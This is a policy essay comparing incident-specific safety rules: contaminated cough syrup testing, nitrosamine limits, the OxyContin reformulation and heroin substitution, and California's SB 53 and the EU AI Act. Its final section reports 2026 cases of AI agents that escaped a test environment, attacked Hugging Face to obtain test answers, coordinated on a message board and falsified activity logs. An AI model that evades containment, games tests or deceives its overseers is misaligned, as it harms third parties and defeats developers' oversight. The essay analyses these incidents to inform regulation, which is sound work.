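Pakistan provides the best evidence of what happens when testing becomes practical. The usual method needs gas chromatography and mass spectrometry equipment, which small manufacturers there seldom own. After foreign laboratories found contaminated Pakistani syrups in 2023, the country's regulator told manufacturers to test propylene glycol, glycerin and sorbitol, and let them send samples to a government laboratory at reasonable cost. Between January 2023 and January 2025, the regulator issued 11 recalls or alerts covering 47 medicines from 19 manufacturers. Testing found contamination in all three ingredients, and one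 drum labelled as propylene glycol was 91% ethylene glycol. UNODC and WHO know of no deaths from Pakistani syrups, so these were near misses.

More inspection does not guarantee the same result. India has carried out risk-based inspections at more than 1,000 premises since December 2022, according to *'Erring pharma companies': Over 1000 cough syrup manufacturers undergo intense audits* (Bajeli-Datt, 2026), yet the 2025 deaths came almost three years into that campaign. Goyal and Raju (2026) investigated three Indian drug companies in *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability* and blame legal loopholes and delayed accountability as well as regulatory failures.

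India has since added two rules. In June 2026, *Assam Spurious Drug Found in May 2026; Probe Underway* (2026) reported that the health ministry had ended an exemption that let shops in small villages sell cough syrup without a licence. In November the national regulator began requiring digital clearance for every batch of high-risk solvents. Business Standard's *CDSCO mandates digital batch-wise clearance for high-risk pharma solvents* (2026) describes industry fears of delays and shortages. Batch clearance is the more promising rule because it makes a skipped check easier to notice. The village rule could backfire if parents without a pharmacy nearby turn to informal sellers. The syrup that killed 12 children in Cameroon in 2023 came from street markets.

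Enforcement was patchy in the United States too. The Medicine Maker's *USP a mission focused on quality and safety* reports more than 40 FDA warning letters since 2019 to manufacturers that tested inadequately or not at all for the two poisons, 33 of them since the start of 2023. The increase probably reflects a more watchful FDA after the deaths abroad, and it makes the benefit of the 2007 guidance hard to judge. No American mass poisoning from contaminated glycerin has been recorded since then, but the list shows none between 1938 and 2006 either. The guidance does not seem to have shifted harm elsewhere.

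### Nitrosamines: from one impurity to a class

Regulators took a broader approach to nitrosamines, a family of chemicals that contain a nitroso group bonded to a nitrogen atom. Many of them cause cancer in animals. *Recent Analytical Methods for N-Nitrosamine Analysis as Impurities in Drug Substances* describes how one of them, NDMA, was found in 2018 in the blood-pressure drug valsartan from a Chinese manufacturer. Recalls of other drugs followed, including the heartburn medicine ranitidine and the diabetes drug metformin.

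Regulators then asked companies to check all chemically made drugs for any nitrosamine. *Quantum chemical calculations of nitrosamine activation and deactivation pathways* explains that this search revealed another group of nitrosamines, which form from the drug molecule itself. Different drugs can produce different nitrosamines, so a list of names would always be out of date. Companies found these impurities because they finally looked for them, not because the valsartan recall had shifted the risk to other drugs.

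Regulators then had to decide how much of each nitrosamine was acceptable. Where good animal data exist, they start with the dose that gives tumours to half the animals. They assume that risk falls in proportion to dose, so the dose expected to cause one extra cancer in 100,000 people over a lifetime is 50,000 times smaller. For NDMA, the starting dose is about 0.096 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 50,000 gives 1.9 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram, or 96 nanograms a day for a person weighing 50 kilograms. *The EU Response to the Presence of Nitrosamine Impurities in Medicines* describes the calculation as very conservative because it uses the most sensitive species and the most sensitive part of the body.

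Many nitrosamines have no such data. European and other regulators set a default limit of 18 nanograms a day, based on the most potent 5% of nitrosamines with known potency. But *What Makes a Potent Nitrosamine?* notes that potency varies by a factor of at least 10,000, so the default was bound to be much too strict for many of them. Regulators could allow more if a close chemical relative had good data, so chemists argued about which relatives were close enough.

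In August 2023 the FDA published a method for assessing nitrosamines from their molecular structure. A nitrosamine usually becomes dangerous when the body's enzymes attack a carbon atom next to the nitroso group, and the method estimates how easily they can do so. A chemist counts the hydrogen atoms on the two neighbouring carbons to get a starting score, then adds points for features that hinder the attack and subtracts points for features that help it.

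| Score | Expected potency | Limit per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | Highest | 26.5 nanograms |
| 2 | High | 100 nanograms |
| 3 | Moderate | 400 nanograms |
| 4 or more | Low | 1,500 nanograms |

A molecule with two hydrogens on each neighbouring carbon starts with a score of 1, and if it has no other relevant features, its limit is 26.5 nanograms. A carboxylic acid group, which hinders the attack, adds 3 points and raises the limit to 1,500 nanograms, nearly 57 times as much. Some structures that enzymes can hardly attack go straight to the highest limit. A company that finds a previously unknown nitrosamine can work out a limit without waiting for an animal study.

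A rule that covers a whole class of compounds will cause some false alarms. A score is a prediction, and where it overstates a compound's potency, companies may reformulate or recall a drug that was safe enough. These cases are hard to count because the harm is too small to observe. Even at ten times the limit, the calculation implies about one extra cancer for every 10,000 people who take the drug daily for life. A patient who suddenly loses a blood-pressure drug may face a larger and more immediate risk.

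The FDA has made this trade-off openly at least once. In 2021, when a nitrosamine found in the anti-smoking drug varenicline led to recalls, the agency temporarily accepted up to 185 nanograms a day instead of 37 to keep the drug available. The 2023 method should reduce such conflicts where it replaces a strict default with a higher limit, though companies still have to pay for the search.

A similar rule for poisoned syrup would be difficult to write. Nitrosamines share a structure, so one scoring method can cover compounds that nobody has found yet, but a trader's next cheap substitute need not resemble diethylene glycol. Lists of dangerous pathogens have a similar weakness. The closest equivalent is the general duty, already in US regulations in 2007, to confirm that every ingredient is what its label says. That duty covers any substitute that the test can distinguish from the real ingredient.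 The infrared test for glycerin could not distinguish it from diethylene glycol.

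## Pharmaceuticals: the reformulation of OxyContin

When the maker of the painkiller OxyContin changed the pill in 2010 to make misuse harder, some people who had been misusing it turned to heroin. They wanted the drug, whereas people who take a poisoned syrup don't want the poison and so don't look for it elsewhere when a test keeps it out of one product. Economists have measured the switch to heroin more directly than anyone has measured substitution in money market funds or payment cards.

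Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin in 1996. Each pill releases oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine, over 12 hours, so it can contain much more of the drug than an ordinary oxycodone pill such as Percocet (10 to 80 milligrams, compared with 2.5 to 10). Anyone who crushed an OxyContin pill could snort or inject the whole dose at once. By 2010, OxyContin was among the best-selling prescription drugs in the United States and among the most widely misused.

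### A pill that is hard to crush

The FDA approved a new version of OxyContin in April 2010. Purdue stopped shipping the old pill on 5 August and began shipping the new one four days later, at the same price. The FDA's notice, *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products ...* (2013), describes a tablet that resists crushing and dissolving and gradually forms a thick gel in water, though people could still swallow too many.

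The reformulation was a company's change to its own product, approved by a regulator and aimed at one form of misuse, so it was not strictly an incident-specific rule. It came closer to one on 16 April 2013, when the FDA decided that Purdue had withdrawn the old pill for safety reasons and refused to consider generic copies of it. Karst (2013), in *“Opioid Spring” Blossoms*, points out that a patent on the original was due to expire that day, so crushable copies might otherwise have followed. The FDA reasoned that both versions relieved pain equally well and the old one was easier to abuse, though it admitted that studies of actual use "suggest, but do not confirm" less snorting and injecting.

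The refusal applied only to OxyContin. Two months later, in *Determination That OPANA ER (Oxymorphone Hydrochloride) Drug Products ...* (2013), the FDA found that the original Opana ER, another long-acting opioid, had not been withdrawn for safety reasons. Heroin deaths had been climbing for more than two years by then, so the OxyContin refusal cannot have started the shift to heroin and at most stopped people from going back.

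### Comparing states that had more or less to lose

Every state got the new pill in the same month, so there was no state without it to compare against. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) therefore uses a natural experiment, an event that affects some places more than others without being planned as a test. In a federal survey covering 2004 to 2009, the share of people who had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common.

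Before 2010, a state's rate of OxyContin misuse was almost unrelated to its heroin death rate, and trends in heroin deaths were nearly identical in high-misuse and low-misuse states. From 2011, deaths rose faster in the high-misuse states. Each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013. No two states were a full point apart, but the gap between Illinois and Rhode Island implies a difference of about 2.2 deaths per 100,000, at a time when the national rate had recently been about 1.

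OxyContin misuse fell by 0.8 points for each point of misuse before the reformulation. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8 gives 3.1, so there were roughly three more heroin deaths a year for every 1,000 fewer people misusing OxyContin.

The design assumes that heroin deaths would have kept moving in parallel across states if Purdue had not reformulated OxyContin. Nobody can observe that, but Alpert and colleagues checked for other explanations. If broader opioid policies had caused the rise in heroin deaths, misuse of painkillers in general should have predicted it, but it did not. Heroin prices did not fall more in high-misuse states than elsewhere, and cocaine deaths up to 2013 showed no similar pattern.

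Alpert and colleagues estimate that the reformulation was responsible for "as much as 80%" of the growth in the heroin death rate between 2010 and 2013. The rate doubled in that period, and they calculate that it would have risen by only 21% without the new pill. This is their best-known figure, but it is weaker than the comparison it comes from because it relies on extrapolating to a state with no OxyContin misuse, and every state had some.

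They found no evidence that fewer people died overall. Their estimates for all overdose deaths are slightly positive, but too noisy to distinguish from zero. Painkiller deaths had already been rising faster in high-misuse states before 2010, so the parallel-trends assumption is much less plausible for the estimate of painkiller deaths prevented than for the estimate of heroin deaths added.

### Dating the change to a month

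Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, first looked at when the trends in oxycodone prescriptions and heroin deaths changed. For each month from 2009 to 2011, they fitted one curve to the data before it and another to the data after it, then chose the month with the sharpest break. That month was August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions and September 2010 for heroin deaths.

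This method assumes instead that nothing else affected both markets in those weeks. A general crackdown on opioids should have affected other opioids too, but none of the seven others that the Drug Enforcement Administration tracks had a significant downturn that quarter.

They then sorted states into four groups by how much oxycodone each had received and how many heroin deaths it already had, a rough guide to how easily people could buy heroin. In three groups, combined opioid and heroin deaths grew more slowly after August 2010. In the fourth, states with plenty of both drugs, these deaths grew slightly faster, if anything. Among states with a lot of oxycodone, those with little heroin did significantly better than those with a lot. That contrast is the best evidence that the new pill's effect depended on what other drugs people could get.

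Evans and colleagues write that, for the country as a whole, "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death". Their test establishes less than that. They could not reject the possibility that combined opioid and heroin deaths continued as before, but the data are too noisy to rule out a modest increase or decrease.

### Why a harder pill can cost lives

A restriction leads people to a substitute only if demand persists and something else can meet it. Demand for opioids persisted after the reformulation because people dependent on them face withdrawal if they stop, and heroin acts on the body in much the same way as oxycodone. Heroin had also become cheaper. Evans and colleagues report that a pure gram cost more than $3,000 in 1981 and less than $500 in 2012, after adjusting for inflation, and Mexican suppliers had begun delivering it in suburbs and small towns.

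Whether the net effect is then good or bad depends on how many people switch and how much more dangerous the substitute is. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15% of people who misuse painkillers die of an opioid overdose each year, against 0.5% of heroin users. Suppose that 1,000 people give up the pills, and everyone who doesn't move to heroin stops using opioids:

| Share who move to heroin | Painkiller deaths avoided per year | Heroin deaths added per year | Net change |
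|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 fewer |
| 30% | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |
| 30%, with heroin twice as deadly | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 more |
| 62% | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 more |

So at these death rates, the change increases deaths once more than three in ten of the people who leave the pills go to heroin, even if the rest quit. The last row uses the share that would produce Alpert and colleagues' 3.1 extra deaths. That share looks high, but they cite a small survey of OxyContin users in treatment that found a similar one: about 23% had moved to heroin, another 10% to other drugs, and only 3% had stopped using drugs. Nearly two-thirds of those who left OxyContin had therefore moved to heroin. The figures are too rough for such close agreement to mean much, and people in treatment are presumably those who found it hardest to quit.

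The table probably overstates the loss. People who crushed OxyContin were at higher risk than the average painkiller misuser, so each one who stopped avoided more risk. If their risk was twice the average, the deaths avoided in the last row rise to 3.0 and nearly offset the deaths added, which is close to what both studies found for the first few years.

Card fraud did not have this problem when it moved online, because the substitute crime was not several times worse for the victim. Self-reported misuse of OxyContin did fall by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, fewer people misused opioids overall, and pain patients kept a drug that worked. But deaths, which account for most of the measured cost of the opioid crisis, did not fall.

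### Fentanyl and hepatitis C

From 2013, dealers increasingly mixed heroin with illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times stronger than heroin. In *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula (2020) extended the state comparison to 2017 and found that fentanyl deaths also rose most where OxyContin misuse had been common. A state with misuse one standard deviation (0.23 points) above the average had about 4.5 more synthetic opioid deaths per 100,000 people in 2017, and 4.7 more overdose deaths of all kinds. Cocaine deaths rose too, but almost all of the increase was in deaths that also involved a synthetic opioid.

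Their explanation is that the new pill enlarged the illegal market, and suppliers met the extra demand with fentanyl, which was cheaper and far stronger than heroin. A person who switched to heroin in 2011 accepted its risks, but by 2015 faced the risks of fentanyl without making a new choice. That shift moves people down to the third row of the table above.

Powell and Pacula estimate that the reformulation raised the national overdose death rate by 1.7 per 100,000 in 2013 and by 11.6 in 2017, more than doubling it. The 2017 estimate, equivalent to nearly 38,000 deaths that year, should be treated with considerable caution. It relies on the same extrapolation to zero misuse, now stretched over seven years, and it implies that overdoses would have fallen after 2010 if Purdue had kept the old pill. Powell and Pacula concede that this implied fall may come from extrapolating too far. Some of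 the difference between states may also reflect which kind of heroin they had. Heroin was mostly a white powder east of the Mississippi and a black tar to the west, and powder is easier to mix with fentanyl.

*Shifting drug markets in North America*, a 2023 review, adds that Germany prescribes opioids at similarly high rates but has had neither a shift to fentanyl nor a rise in overdose deaths. This comparison is a good argument against blaming prescribing alone, but it is less relevant to the reformulation, which matters because it cut off a supply people already depended on.

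The reformulated pill was designed partly to stop people injecting, but heroin users often inject, and shared needles spread disease. Powell and Pacula cite two studies that link the reformulation to more infections, one of them on hepatitis C. *The opioid mortality epidemic in North America*, a 2020 review, describes hepatitis C rising in some places among younger people who had misused prescription opioids before they began injecting. Counts of overdose deaths do not include this harm.

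### Was it the pill?

Heroin use was already growing before August 2010, and a 2016 medical review concluded from this that the reformulation was not the main cause of the increase. Alpert and colleagues agree that heroin deaths had risen slowly since 2007 but reply that a slow rise can't explain a sudden break in the trend in 2010. The growing supply of heroin is not much of a rival explanation either, because without cheap heroin people would have had less to switch to.

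Other restrictions introduced at about the same time are harder to rule out as a cause of the rise in heroin deaths. States were setting up databases to catch patients who collected prescriptions from several doctors, and Florida was closing its "pill mills", clinics that sold opioids to almost anyone, including buyers from other states. A quarter of the country's oxycodone shipments went to Florida in 2009. Evans and colleagues found that heroin deaths rose in the same way whether or not a state had an early database. Most of Florida's measures took effect only in the second half of 2011, and even in states with little connection to its clinics, heroin deaths rose 3.5-fold by the end of 2014. Evans and colleagues estimated that the crackdown accounted for no more than a quarter of the rise in states whose residents had used the clinics.

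The strongest challenge concerns generic oxycodone, which people could still crush. *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021) found that most OxyContin users in its data moved to generic oxycodone and that heroin deaths were highest where generic use had been high, according to *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments ...* (Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues, 2024). On this account, people went to heroin later, when the generics also became scarce.

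Lundstrom and colleagues tested the idea on 9,419 opioid deaths in West Virginia, asking which date best explains when the mix of deaths began to shift from prescription to illegal drugs. The summer of 2011, when shipments of opioid pills to the state peaked, fitted better than the reformulation a year earlier. But when they measured shipments by the total strength of the drugs instead of the number of pills, the peak came in late 2012 and fitted worse than the reformulation. The 2011 result comes from a single state and depends on how shipments are measured, so it is not enough to overturn the national comparisons. Alpert and colleagues' estimate also shrinks only slightly, from 2.5 to 2.2, when they leave out Florida, Kentucky and West Virginia.

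Lundstrom and colleagues also list studies that cast doubt on a mass switch from OxyContin to heroin. In one, people who misused OxyContin before the reformulation were less likely to start heroin than those who misused other opioids. Another, using insurance records, found no overall effect on overdoses, though insured patients may not be the people most likely to buy heroin. Attendees at a 2020 FDA meeting heard that snorting and injecting of OxyContin had fallen while swallowing it had increased.

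The objections make the 80% figure hard to defend. They weaken the case for substitution much less, since in Zhang and Guth's version people switch twice, first to a generic and then to heroin. The remaining dispute is over how much of the blame belongs to reformulating this one pill and how much to the general tightening of prescription supply.

### Fewer new users?

The best remaining defence of the reformulation is that it might prevent new cases of dependence. The harm falls on people who already depend on the old pill, so it would appear in death counts before any benefit to people who would otherwise have started later. Heroin users who die of an overdose typically do so five to ten years after they start, so that benefit would take years to appear.

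Powell and Pacula used treatment records to check whether fewer people were becoming dependent on opioids. If so, first-time admissions for opioid treatment should have fallen in the states most exposed to the new pill, but they rose through most of the years to 2017. This counts against a large benefit but doesn't rule one out, because people may enter treatment years after they begin misusing opioids. Someone who was crushing OxyContin in 2010 and first sought help in 2015 also appears as a first-time admission.

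Evans and colleagues roughly estimated that the reformulation would eventually prevent about 120 deaths a year, or fewer if fentanyl stays in the heroin supply. That is small for a country that lost more than 10,000 people to heroin in 2014. Alpert and colleagues think such a pill may work better in countries where opioid misuse is only beginning, because far fewer people there would have reason to look for a substitute.

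## AI laws on catastrophic harm, and the agent break-ins of 2026

The company that reformulated OxyContin, like the regulators in the earlier cases, was responding to harm that had already happened. But legislators wrote the first American laws on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) for disasters that nobody had yet seen.

California's legislature passed the first such bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, undergo yearly outside audits, and keep a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that eight of the state's members of Congress called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", and that some technology executives dismissed them as science fiction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In September 2025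 he signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

No incident prompted SB 53, so it is not an incident-specific rule. But its duties apply to harms it names, and in 2026 it was tested as incident-specific rules are, when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. The agents' actions closely resembled two of the harms in the law, but on a much smaller scale, and a state official said that the best-known break-in did not have to be reported.

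### What SB 53 counts

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted law, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

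A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

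Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law lists four kinds:

1. Someone gets at a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour) without authorisation, and death or injury results.
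2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered harm.

The list of critical safety incidents was probably broader until a few days before the final votes. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists changes that addressed opponents' concerns. One limited some kinds of incident to cases of actual harm. Others dropped independent audits due to start in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*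 (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The analysis doesn't name the kinds of incident that legislators narrowed. However, only the clauses on weights and loss of control now depend on death or injury, so at least one of them presumably covered more before. If legislators narrowed the loss-of-control clause, that may explain why the break-ins of 2026 fell outside the law.

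Newsom's office has since defended SB 53 as a law designed to be updated. Every year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The yearly review doesn't include the definition of "critical safety incident", so it covers who has to report but not what they have to report. Within two months of the law's signing, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had criticised it as hard to update (*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, 2025).

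### New York and Illinois

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes the laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) as similar frameworks inspired by California's SB 53. The clearest difference is the deadline for reporting an incident, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives as 72 hours under RAISE, compared with California's 15 days.

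A shorter deadline helps only if the law covers the incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, finds that requirements in the American states and the EU fall short, and its first recommendation is to include near misses.

### The European definition

The weakness in the EU's AI Act comes from the order in which legislators wrote it. The Act began as a law about AI systems with a specific purpose, such as software that screens job applicants. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, legislators added a part on general-purpose models. Providers of the most powerful models must now report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. But as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains, the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, and nobody adapted the definition when the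 part on models went in. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The bar is in one way lower than California's, because the list has no threshold like 50 casualties or $1 billion. But the list is suited to physical accidents. LawAI reports that "property" appears to mean physical objects, at least where AI systems are concerned, so an attack that only steals or corrupts data is hard to fit under it. SB 53 avoids this problem by defining property as tangible or intangible.

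The Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, includes a similar reporting commitment. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act and says it will follow its own interpretation.

The Code also requires its signatories to assess and deal with four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offences; and harmful manipulation. Their duty to report is narrower. If nobody dies and nothing physical breaks, it clearly covers only "serious" cyber offences. Signatories might not have to report an agent that escaped their control without attacking anything, even though loss of control is one of the four risks.

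### Three break-ins

The agents in these cases were AI models that carry out long series of actions on computers without a person directing each step. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software written in the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login credentials. In June, an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, was breached.

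The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities and had reduced their safeguards to measure those abilities fully. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research systems and of Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, they were after the test answers. About 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. Some falsified parts of their activity logs.

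OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack publicly and notified the AI Office. It did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office, and according to LawAI, OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Australian breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, told a California legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

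OpenAI also let outside investigators, including the nonprofit METR, examine the attack on terms it set. They could look only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. A regulator with investigative powers would have wanted to know about both.

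More incidents came to light over the following months, involving models from Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI. GovAI points out that the public learned of them through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators, not through mandatory reporting.

### Why the break-ins fell outside the definitions

SB 53's four clauses apply only if the incident involves a frontier model. OpenAI attributes most of the Hugging Face attack to an internal model it did not intend to release, and LawAI notes that public data do not confirm whether training that model took more than 10^26 operations, the law's threshold for a frontier model. If it took less, SB 53 encourages a report but does not require one, whatever the model did. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part and might have brought the attack within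 the law.

If at least one of them was a frontier model, the four clauses apply like this:

| SB 53 clause | What fits the Hugging Face attack | What is missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights | Agents compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems | No known injury, and no public evidence that weights were involved |
| Catastrophic risk materialises | A cyberattack without human oversight, by models that evaded their developer's control | No known harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
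| Loss of control | Agents left their test environment and attacked another company | No known injury |
| Deception of the developer | Agents falsified activity logs | Whether this showed "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The clauses on catastrophic risk and loss of control describe the attack fairly well. Legislators had thought of this kind of attack, but it did too little damage for the clauses to apply.

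The deception clause gives the best argument that OpenAI did have to report. Falsifying logs deceives the people who monitor them. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, since the test was of hacking and there is no sign that OpenAI designed it to make agents deceive their own developer. The deception must also have demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents attacked another company, some of them with falsified logs, which looks like evidence that a much larger attack has become more likely. A developer could answer that it has fixed the weaknesses and learned nothing new from the episode about the chance of 50 deaths. LawAI says a developer cannot make this judgement with confidence, which seems right. It also means that Snow's answer to the legislators was more definite than the law's wording.

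The RubyGems and Australian cases could be reportable only under the deception clause, and only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI.

The European rule is less clear than OpenAI's decision to notify the AI Office suggests. Nobody died at Hugging Face, the company is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing physical broke, so the attack fits none of the four items in the Act itself. It counts only under the Commission's guidelines and the Code, and then only if the breach was "serious", a word that neither document defines for this purpose. LawAI finds support for calling the breach serious in the number of agents, the controls they got past and the falsified records.

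The Act broadly applies to models on the EU market, so it is also unclear whether it covers the model behind most of the attack, which was not for sale anywhere. LawAI argues that the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, was enough to trigger the duty to report. The duty applies even when a model contributes only indirectly to an incident, and a report that left out the main attacker would be useless. But if all the agents had been internal models, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

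The same uncertainty may explain why the AI Office heard about Hugging Face but not about RubyGems. Packages that try to steal credentials sound like a cybersecurity breach, but a company could reasonably doubt that they amount to a serious one. The Australian breach is also difficult because it happened outside the EU, and the item on fundamental rights concerns duties under EU law.

### Displacement or a coverage gap?

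The break-ins would count as displacement only if these laws had helped cause them. Of the four paths, interaction comes closest. The Hugging Face attack came from a test of a dangerous ability, and both laws call for such tests. The AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most powerful models, and under the Code, companies are expected to report results for a "fully elicited" model, meaning one whose developer has tried to bring out all its abilities. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. If OpenAI ran the test only because a rule required it, the attack would resemble Überlingen, where a required safeguard created a new danger.

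That is unlikely, because developers were testing for dangerous abilities before either law required it. According to SB 53's findings, the major companies had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. A company that sells models for security work also has commercial reasons to measure how well they hack. LawAI notes that agents have compromised outside systems during training as well as evaluation, and companies don't train models to comply with safety laws. Still, as more rules demand tests with safeguards turned down, there will be more tests that can go wrong, so a rule that requires such a test should also cover how the developer contains it.

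Substitution doesn't fit this case, because nobody seems to have chosen these methods to get around the law. The agents were trying to cheat on a test. There is no evidence that OpenAI kept its strongest model internal to avoid SB 53's duty to publish a report when it releases a new model, though it could have. The law's framework requirements also cover internal use.

SB 53 gave safety teams little reason to neglect the security of their own tests while preparing for bioweapons and billion-dollar attacks. It lists AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the risks it covers, and it requires large developers to address the risk that a model will get round oversight during internal use.

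Anticipation is more of a worry for the future. LawAI points out that because SB 53 requires a company to summarise whatever internal-risk assessments it carries out, a company that wants to tell the state less can assess less. If it then missed a danger it would otherwise have found, the reporting rule would have contributed to any resulting harm. No one has shown that this happened before the break-ins.

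This evidence suggests that the break-ins exposed a gap in the law's coverage, not displacement. The gap was known. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that none of the frontier companies met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. There is a case for high thresholds, because officials who receive hundreds of trivial reports may miss the important one. Cal OES told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

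But a threshold based on damage excludes near misses, which are often the least harmful warnings. The near collision over Yaizu, for example, would not have met a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, even though it was a warning of the Überlingen collision.

The RubyGems incident might have been such a warning. If SB 53 had covered it and OpenAI had discovered it promptly, Cal OES would have had a report by mid-June, weeks before agents compromised Hugging Face. It is much less clear that a report would have prevented the attack. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand a technical investigation and doesn't let it share reports with other developers. OpenAI was the company best placed to fix the problem, and it would already have had to know about the incident to report it. A broader definition could at most have added outside pressure on OpenAI to act on what it knew.

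Despite the gap in SB 53, other laws could still apply to the attack. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its products lack adequate safeguards. LawAI thinks prosecutors could also try using the federal law against computer hacking, though courts would first have to settle difficult questions about intent when no person chose the target. General laws like these can apply to harms that nobody foresaw, but usually only after the harm has happened, and a lawsuit is a slow way for a regulator to find out what happened.

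### California's answer

OpenAI was among the first to ask for a stronger rule. According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), the company urged California in August to toughen SB 53, a law it had opposed.

Newsom acted on 18 September. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave officials until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI laws, and asked them to consider at least four:

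- placing independent verification organisations inside the large developers' laboratories to carry out audits
- independent checks of the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies file
- a kill switch for frontier models, with outside checks that it keeps working
- a broader definition of critical safety incidents, to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover those that large developers had recently reported.

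Only the new definition is tied directly to the break-ins. Outside audits and the kill switch were in SB 1047, and independent audits stayed in SB 53 until late amendments removed them. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. As with the Shipman murders and the Cerritos collision, some of the remedies predated the events.

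It is harder to say whether SB 1047 would have made a difference. Wiener believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group that sponsored SB 53, says SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits earlier. An auditor might have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment, or might have examined other things instead. The kill switch would probably have done little by itself, because people have to notice an attack before they can stop it, and according to the order, some agents worked undetected for months.

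The recommendations came out on 18 November and go well beyond the four items in the order. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them.

| Recommendation | Link to the break-ins |
|---|---|
| Broader incident reporting | Direct: the order asked for a definition that covers them |
| Containment and shutdown plans that outsiders verify, and state power to order an emergency shutdown | Partial: agents did escape containment, but the kill switch dates from SB 1047 |
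| Independent testing throughout training, development and release | Partial: the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test, but testers could look for any danger |
| Baseline safety standards that the state sets for all AI companies | General |
| Power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input | None: this is another harm that officials fear but have not yet seen |

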